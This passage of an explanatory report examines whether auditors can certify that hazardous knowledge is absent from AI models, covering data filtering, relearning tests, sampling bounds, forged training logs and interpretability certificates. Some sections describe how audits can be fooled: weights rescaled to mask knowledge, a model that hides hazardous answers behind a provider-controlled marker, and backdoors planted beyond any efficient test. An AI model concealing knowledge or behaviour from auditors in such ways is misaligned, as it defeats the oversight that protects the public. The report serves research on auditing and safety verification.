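new weights = (1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + αβ × (random noise)

α sets how much of the old model to destroy, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged copy. More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

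Those figures come from the language and arithmetic tests. On WMDP, with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method also slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the original. Even if the method works well at full scale, it gives a different kind of evidence from filtering. The teacher did learn the hazardous material, so the claim that the student lacks it depends on how little the teacher's outputs revealed.

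### What a filter misses

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the documents on the unwanted topic in a test set, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were on that topic.

The 98% is only partly reassuring, because the test could not show how many web pages discuss the topic without using two of the listed terms. Most of the on-topic test documents were scientific papers, or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and the blocklist terms came from papers in the same collection. The test set also included ordinary web pages, but the researchers had taken these from pages that the blocklist had already flagged.

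Even a miss rate of 2% leaves a lot behind in a large collection. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of the 410 million web documents were on the topic. The number that passed the filter would be

410,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 82,000 documents.

At the collection's average of about 1,200 tokens per document, these documents would total roughly 100 million tokens. A collection of 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as large, would contain about 2.5 million such documents. Most would be of little use to an attacker, and a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training data. But if even one document contains a fact, the claim that the fact was never in the training data is false.

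*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. A developer who filters whole documents must then either keep such passages or discard the good text around them. The paper concerns filtering individual tokens instead.

An auditor would need the training data, or at least the filter and a sample of what it let through, to check a claim that knowledge was excluded. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result. O'Brien and colleagues published their own code and models but withheld the documents they filtered out as a precaution.

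### What models learn from permitted text

Even with a perfect filter, a model could work out some removed facts from the remaining documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that did not seem to be in their training data.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well protein models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As they increased the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the improvement from non-viral proteins alone, although with so few viral tests the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. Filtering had more effect on larger models, but the larger filtered models still predicted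 the effects of viral mutations better than the smaller filtered ones.

How much a model can infer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because only a small share of documents contain them, whereas a model does not need precise facts to write abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It adds that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data gives rise to a model's capabilities.

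### Why slow relearning does not prove absence

The main evidence that filtering, masking and distillation remove knowledge rather than hide it is that the resulting models relearn it slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information left in a model does not determine how fast it relearns.

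If filtering is complete, so that training uses only the permitted documents, and these are statistically independent of the removed ones, then the weights and the removed documents have zero mutual information. This is similar to what Deeb and Roger require for the removal of a fact. It doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the removed material slowly, because models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds.

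One of their examples has only two weights, *a* and *b*. The model receives an input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs *abx*. The task is to output *x* itself, so the model needs *ab* = 1. The loss is

½(*ab* − 1)².

Suppose one version of the model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. Both output 0 for every input, so their outputs contain no information about the right answer, and no test of those outputs could tell the versions apart. Training changes *a* in proportion to *b*(1 − *ab*) and *b* in proportion to *a*(1 − *ab*). In the first version, one step of size 1 raises *a* to 1, which solves the task. In the second, both changes are zero, so the model never learns it.

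The same thing happens in large networks, where one can rescale some of the weights without changing any output. Rescaling does not change how much information the weights contain, but it changes how training moves them. Any guarantee based on information alone must therefore hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that an adversary could easily produce.

The reverse can happen too, with the information remaining in the weights while its effect on the outputs almost vanishes. Suppose that a model has one weight, which starts at zero, and that each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards a target. A single step on a secret, which is either 1 or −1, leaves the weight at 0.1 or −0.1. If 100 further steps then pull it towards zero, its size falls to

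0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000003.

The output is now almost the same for either secret, but the sign of the weight still reveals which one it was. These numbers illustrate a general result that Rosati and colleagues prove about the order of training examples.

They then returned to the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one on WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 held-out questions. They did the same with a copy of each model, rescaled so that the filtered copy would learn faster and the unfiltered copy more slowly. Rescaling took little compute and no extra data, and it didn't change the models' answers before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

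| Model | Accuracy on practice questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the practice questions, the filtered model's apparent resistance disappeared after rescaling. When the researchers slowed the unfiltered model instead, it looked more resistant than the filtered one, even though it had trained on the hazardous documents. On the held-out questions, speeding up the filtered model narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 questions.

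Rosati and colleagues call the original results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were scaled, but elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this amount of fine-tuning. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Their fine-tuning was much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and used questions instead of scientific papers. They also did not try to speed up the unfiltered model, although by their own argument the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model. If they had, the unfiltered model might have regained its lead.

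Another of their experiments gives a different reason to doubt relearning speed as a test. They taught a small language model to sort certain kinds of news articles, then removed the skill by training its activations on those articles to resemble its activations on other articles. The model needed about 250 steps to regain the skill. A copy that had never been trained on the task needed only 75, so judging by speed alone, it would have seemed to have more of the skill than the model that had learned it. The comparison is imperfect because the copy was much worse at sorting the other articles. Rescaling one of the models from which the skill had been removed cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

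Relearning speed is therefore a weak measure of whether knowledge is absent. A model may relearn slowly because it lacks the knowledge or because its weights are scaled in a way that slows training. It may relearn quickly because it still had the knowledge or because ordinary training had given it everything it needed to learn the subject. Missing knowledge may well explain the differences in speed in *Deep Ignorance*, in Lee and colleagues' distilled students, and in the 350-step result for selective gradient masking, but speed alone does not establish this.

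The criticism does not affect the training record. If the developer removed every document containing a fact, that remains true however fast the model later learns the fact. The criticism also does not undermine Deeb and Roger's strongest results, which depend on whether the model recovers held-out facts, not on how fast. It does make the result less certain when the model recovers none of them, since a rescaled copy of the same model might have recovered them in the same number of steps.

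## What a guarantee of absence can cover

A regulator may ask for a guarantee that a fact is absent, which a failed search doesn't provide. The closest an auditor can come is a certificate, a proven or statistically bounded statement about a model that holds over a stated range of inputs or changes. Some certificates need only a few hundred answers from the model. How strongly a certificate supports the claim that a fact is absent depends on the range it covers.

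### A thousand clean answers

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same question 1,000 times, with the usual randomness in its output, and a certain fact never comes up. If the fact appears in a share *p* of all answers to that question, the chance of *n* answers without it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have turned up the fact more than 95% of the time. For large *n*, the solution is

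*p* ≈ ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.3%. If users sent a billion similar queries, the model would state the fact three million times at that rate. The auditor would need a billion answers without the fact to lower that figure to three.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply this kind of bound to unlearned models. Their version also covers tests in which the fact does appear. For example, one appearance in 1,000 answers raises the bound to about 0.47%. They point out that most tests of unlearning look at only one answer, the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. On such a test, a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels seemed to know nothing about them. When Scholten and colleagues sampled its answers at random, some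 contained the correct keyword, and for 38% of the questions the upper bound was above 10%.

A bound on partial leaks is more expensive. If an answer can reveal anything from none to all of a passage, Scholten and colleagues use a bound that holds for every degree of leakage at once, which adds a margin of

√(ln(20) / 2*n*).

For 1,024 answers, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so even a test that finds no leakage gives a bound of 3.8%, about 13 times the yes-or-no bound. An auditor can avoid this looser bound by deciding beforehand how much leakage counts as a failure.

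A low rate per answer may not protect against a persistent user. At a rate of 0.3%, someone who kept asking would have an even chance of seeing the fact within about 230 attempts. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises evaluations that average over single answers because they hide how the chance of a leak grows with repeated attempts. In one example from the paper, the first token of the sensitive answer is improbable, but once the model produces it, the model assigns much higher probability to the tokens that follow.

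The 3/*n* bound applies only to the question the auditor asked or, if the auditor drew questions at random, to the distribution they came from. Suppose one prompt in a million always makes the model state the fact. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the auditor would correctly report an average rate below 0.3%. An attacker who found the prompt would still get the fact on the first attempt.

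The auditor could bound the rate for each prompt separately. With a million prompts, being 95% confident that all million rates are at most 0.3% would take about 5,600 answers per prompt, or 5.6 billion in total. Those prompts would still be a negligible share of the ones an attacker could write. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold only for fixed inputs.

The bound also does not cover what the weights store. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model designed to retain hazardous knowledge. It gives hazardous answers only when a special marker opens its reply, and refuses otherwise. The provider's software controls the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt gets a refusal. An auditor who sampled the hosted model without the marker could collect thousands of clean answers and issue a valid certificate about them, although the knowledge would still be in the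 weights. Gekhman and colleagues found that even a model without such a design can recognise an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples.

### Certificates over many prompts

An auditor can make a certificate cover more prompts by defining a probability distribution over prompts and sampling from it. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) does this for questions that require a model to combine several pieces of text.

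For each of 50 entities in a knowledge base built from Wikidata, a program picked a random path that began at that entity and followed relations through two to five entities in all. It turned the path into a question about the last entity, randomly choosing one of the known names for each entity and relation. The prompt also contained a passage about every entity on the path and a list of possible answers. In a harder version, the program shuffled the passages and added others that might lead the model down a wrong path.

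Each starting entity defined a distribution over far too many prompts to list. Chaudhary and colleagues drew 250 prompts from each distribution, counted the correct answers and computed a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer. One certificate took 10 to 20 minutes. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds over the 50 distributions, and the accuracy on a fixed set of plain questions.

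| Model | Fixed questions | Certified range, plain prompts | Certified range, distracting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Phi-3 14B | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% |

The width of each range depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible prompts, so 250 samples are enough. But the guarantee holds only for prompts drawn in the stated way. Adding distracting text took three of the four models outside the ranges certified for plain prompts and brought Llama close to the lower edge of its range. An attacker who searches for an effective prompt moves much further from the original distribution than adding distracting text does.

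These certificates concern how well a model uses text in the prompt, not what its weights store. To adapt the method to test for absence, an auditor could define a distribution of questions about one hazardous fact, leave the fact out of the prompts, and compute an upper bound on the rate of correct answers. If none of 250 answers contained the fact, the bound would be about 1.2%.

Chaudhary and colleagues certify a probability because a yes-or-no certificate that a property holds for every prompt fails as soon as someone constructs one exception. "This model cannot state the fact" is a claim about every prompt, so a single prompt that gets the model to state the fact would disprove it.

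Later work uses distributions closer to what an adversary might do. *Lumos* (2025) includes a certificate that a model refuses to give harmful answers throughout a three-turn conversation, whose questions come from a set of seven about buying illegal drugs. In one version, the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last. The certificate covers only conversations built from those seven questions, and a model can pass by refusing to say what it knows.

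*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a language model is a finite object, with fixed weights and a limited amount of computation per token. In principle, a program could therefore settle a question about the model's answers to all prompts up to a fixed length by checking every one, but there are far too many to check. The same paper argues that once software connects the model to external memory and tools, no procedure can decide in general whether the combined system is safe. Such a system might also look up a fact that the model's weights lack.

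### The same weights with and without an example

Instead of testing what a model says, an auditor might try to prove that certain training data no longer affects it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that the weights alone cannot prove this. Their argument goes as follows:

1. At each training step, the developer computes how each example in a batch would change the weights and applies the average change.
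2. Different batches can have the same average, or nearly the same.
3. A developer who has promised to remove an example can look up every step that used it and find, for each, a substitute batch without the example that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.
4. The developer writes the substitute batches into the training log. The recorded weights at each step stay as they were, and so does the final model.
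5. A verifier who repeats each step with the listed batch gets the recorded weights, within the small error that differences in hardware would cause anyway. The log passes.
6. The same weights therefore have one plausible history that includes the example and another that does not. Nothing in the weights shows which is true.

A model with a single weight, *w*, illustrates the second step. Suppose each training example is a number *x* and moves the weight in proportion to *x* − *w*. A batch containing 2 and 4 then has the same effect as a batch containing 1 and 5. If someone asks the developer to remove the 4, the developer can claim to have used 1 and 5 instead.

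Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It undermines any definition of unlearning that requires only that the weights be close to some that training without the example could have produced. Where forging is possible, the original weights already meet that definition, so the developer could change nothing and still claim that the model had unlearned the example.

Substitute batches are easiest to find when batches are large, because large averages vary little. If the changes caused by single examples have a total variance of *σ*², the average change for a batch of *b* random examples lies further than *ε* from the overall mean with a probability of at most

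*σ*² / (*bε*²).

For example, suppose *σ*² = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *b* = 1,000. The probability that a random batch lies more than 0.1 from the mean is then at most 10%. Two random batches will both lie within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 81% of the time. With larger batches, the developer can get as close a match as the verifier demands, short of an exact one.

Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but not on language models. They sampled random batches from the data, excluding the unwanted example, and kept the best match. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew every substitute from a set of only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

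### Influence and possession

The forging argument concerns a training example's influence on a model, which is different from whether the model knows a fact. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and only one was used, the builder can return the unused one to whichever friend asks and leave the castle intact. Similarly, retraining a model without a document removes that document's influence, but the model may still know a fact from it if another document states the same fact.

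Conversely, a model may be trained on a document once and pick up a little of its style without learning the date it contains. The document then has some influence on the weights, but no one could recover the date from them.

Forging the log can't hide a fact that the model outputs. Forging doesn't change the weights, so a model that output someone's birthday before its developer forged the log will still output it afterwards. An auditor who elicits the birthday has shown that the model contains it, regardless of what is in the log. The log would then imply that the model learned the birthday from batches that never mentioned it. This is possible only because the developer chose those batches to match changes that the birthday had caused, so the information entered through that choice.

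For an auditor concerned with hazardous knowledge, forging therefore mainly threatens claims of absence that rest on a training record. If nobody has managed to elicit a hazardous fact from the model, a false record could make the evidence for its absence look stronger than it is.

### Proving the procedure

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only which procedure it followed. That procedure must remove an example's effect, for example by retraining the model without it, and the developer must let outsiders check the evidence that it carried the procedure out. The same holds for data filtering, where the claim is that a certain filter ran on certain data and that training used only the data that passed.

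One source of such evidence is verifiable computation, cryptographic methods that let an outsider confirm that a developer ran a given calculation on given data. This is not enough by itself because, as *zkUnlearner* (2025) points out, a dishonest developer can run a verifiable calculation on substitute batches. Thudi and colleagues suggest adding restrictions on where the data came from, but leave the details to future work. Because the forger is free to choose the batches, the rules would probably also have to specify how a developer selects them.

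Later studies suggest that forging is less of a practical threat than the 2021 paper implies. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that a verifier could easily detect the existing attacks. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) reports that the forged batches in that study typically caused larger errors than ordinary randomness in training does. A verifier who tolerated only ordinary errors would therefore catch most of the forged batches.

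Dixit and colleagues also prove that suitable substitutes are rare. Suppose *d* numbers describe each data point and the verifier allows an error of *ε*. Under their assumptions, the share of possible data points that would work as substitutes shrinks roughly as *ε* raised to the power (*d* − *r*)/2, where *r* depends on the model and is 2 for linear regression. With *d* = 100, *r* = 2 and *ε* = 0.01, this share is 10⁻⁹⁸, ignoring constant factors. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests on the batches might reveal. But the proof treats data as continuous, and text consists of separate tokens, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to language models.

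None of this helps an auditor who has only the final weights, and so has no training steps to repeat or batches to inspect. Repeating every step for a large language model would also cost about as much as training it. Thudi and colleagues propose that a regulator could bear the cost of verification on behalf of users.

### The price of "some" and the price of "none"

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims about a network's inner workings a finite number of experiments can certify, and how much experimentation this takes. Its certificates are rules for deciding when to assert a claim. A rule is valid at the 5% level if following it leads to asserting a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever the network is like inside and however long the experiment runs.

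The cost depends on a quantity they call the information distance, *D*. It measures how much one experiment, on average, helps to distinguish the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim would be false. A rule that is sure to assert a true claim needs an average of at least

ln(20) / *D*

experiments at the 5% level. If *D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

This formula gives the 3/*n* rule again when applied to sampling. Suppose that a model never states a certain fact, and an auditor wants to certify that it states the fact in less than 0.3% of answers. The nearest model that would falsify this claim states the fact in exactly 0.3% of answers, so *D* = −ln(1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.003 and the auditor needs at least about 1,000 answers. If the auditor instead wants to certify that the rate is exactly zero, the models that would falsify the claim include ones with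 rates arbitrarily close to zero. *D* is then zero, so sampling can never certify the claim.

He and colleagues tested their certificates on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They used seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters and three tasks, though not every model did every task:

- choosing the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to";
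- naming a country's capital;
- answering multiple-choice questions with four options.

Each experiment used two prompts with different answers, such as the capitals of two countries. While the model processed the first prompt, the researchers replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with the outputs those heads gave for the second. The experiment succeeded if the model then preferred the second answer. A set of heads was sufficient to carry the answer if replacing its outputs succeeded more than, say, 90% of the time.

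To certify that a sufficient set of a given size exists, the researchers needed only one example, which they looked for beforehand. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 experiments for each. Before each test, they also predicted a range for the number of experiments, and 89% of the certificates fell within it.

To certify that no smaller set is sufficient, they had to rule out every smaller set. They succeeded for all 118 claims of this kind, but the number of experiments rose steeply with the size of the sets. Ruling out each individual head took about 1,000 experiments per model, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

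Most sets were easy to reject. If a pair of heads succeeded at least 90% of the time, the probability of two failures in a row would be at most 1%, so the researchers needed about two experiments per pair in models with 336 heads. The difficulty is the number of sets. The last two estimates in this table are extrapolations that also assume two experiments per set.

| Heads in each set | Number of sets among 336 heads | Experiments to rule out all of them |
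|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | about 700 |
| 2 | 56,280 | about 113,000 |
| 3 | 6.3 million | about 12.5 million |
| 4 | 522 million | about 1 billion |

In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling capitals, that set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, although all three models got at least 99.9% of the answers right. A certificate about one model therefore does not apply to another that behaves the same way, and an auditor would need a new certificate after any change to the weights.

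Certificates also guard against errors that come from the usual practice of measuring success on a batch of prompts and reading off the result. When He and colleagues tested this practice on six versions of GPT-2 with 100 prompts, it produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. The certificates produced no such claims in 3,600 trials.

These experiments identify heads that pass an answer on to the last token. The fact itself may lie in other weights, so the experiments do not show that any fact is absent. But an auditor looking for a hazardous fact faces the same asymmetry, because finding one prompt that elicits the fact is easier than ruling out every prompt. With 336 heads, ruling out every set of four is already a very large job, and an adversary can choose from far more prompts than there are such sets.

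### Outputs, weights and training records

The kind of guarantee an auditor can give depends on what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Guarantee | Access needed | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| A fact appears in less than a stated share of answers to prompts drawn in a stated way | Outputs | That users get the same model with the same settings |
| A certain set of components carries an answer, or no small set does | Weights, or a way to change activations during a run | That the developer deployed these weights |
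| A stated amount of fine-tuning does not bring a fact back | Weights, or a service that fine-tunes them | That an adversary will not use different data or more training |
| Training used no document that contains the fact | Training data and a verifiable record of the procedure | That the record is complete and the search for documents missed nothing |

Outputs are the easiest evidence to obtain, and the certificates of Chaudhary and colleagues work on models that developers offer only through an online service. But outputs alone cannot settle some questions. Two tiny networks built by He and colleagues, for example, have differently connected units but give identical outputs for the same inputs when read after two steps, so no number of such tests can tell them apart. Recording just one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. An auditor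 with the weights can do much more, including fine-tuning. However, a guarantee about fine-tuning has to specify the method, since Rosati and colleagues showed that models with identical outputs may relearn at different speeds.

Even with access to a model, an auditor who suspects its developer of dishonesty cannot rely on tests alone. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in certain models that no efficient test will find. Their result concerns deliberate planting and gives no reason to think that knowledge from ordinary training is as hard to find.

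Developers' published safety policies may promise much less than any of these guarantees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework as describing WMDP as a proxy test for hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for methods that remove it. This wording describes a test but does not state that the knowledge is absent. The assessors found no process for proving that the developer's checks were sufficient, and scored it 10% on that point. They scored it 0% for stating the assumptions on which the checks depend.

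The assessors suggest that the developer could cite unlearning methods' WMDP results as evidence. They would be weak evidence unless the tests included fine-tuning, which has often restored correct answers in models that had scored near chance.
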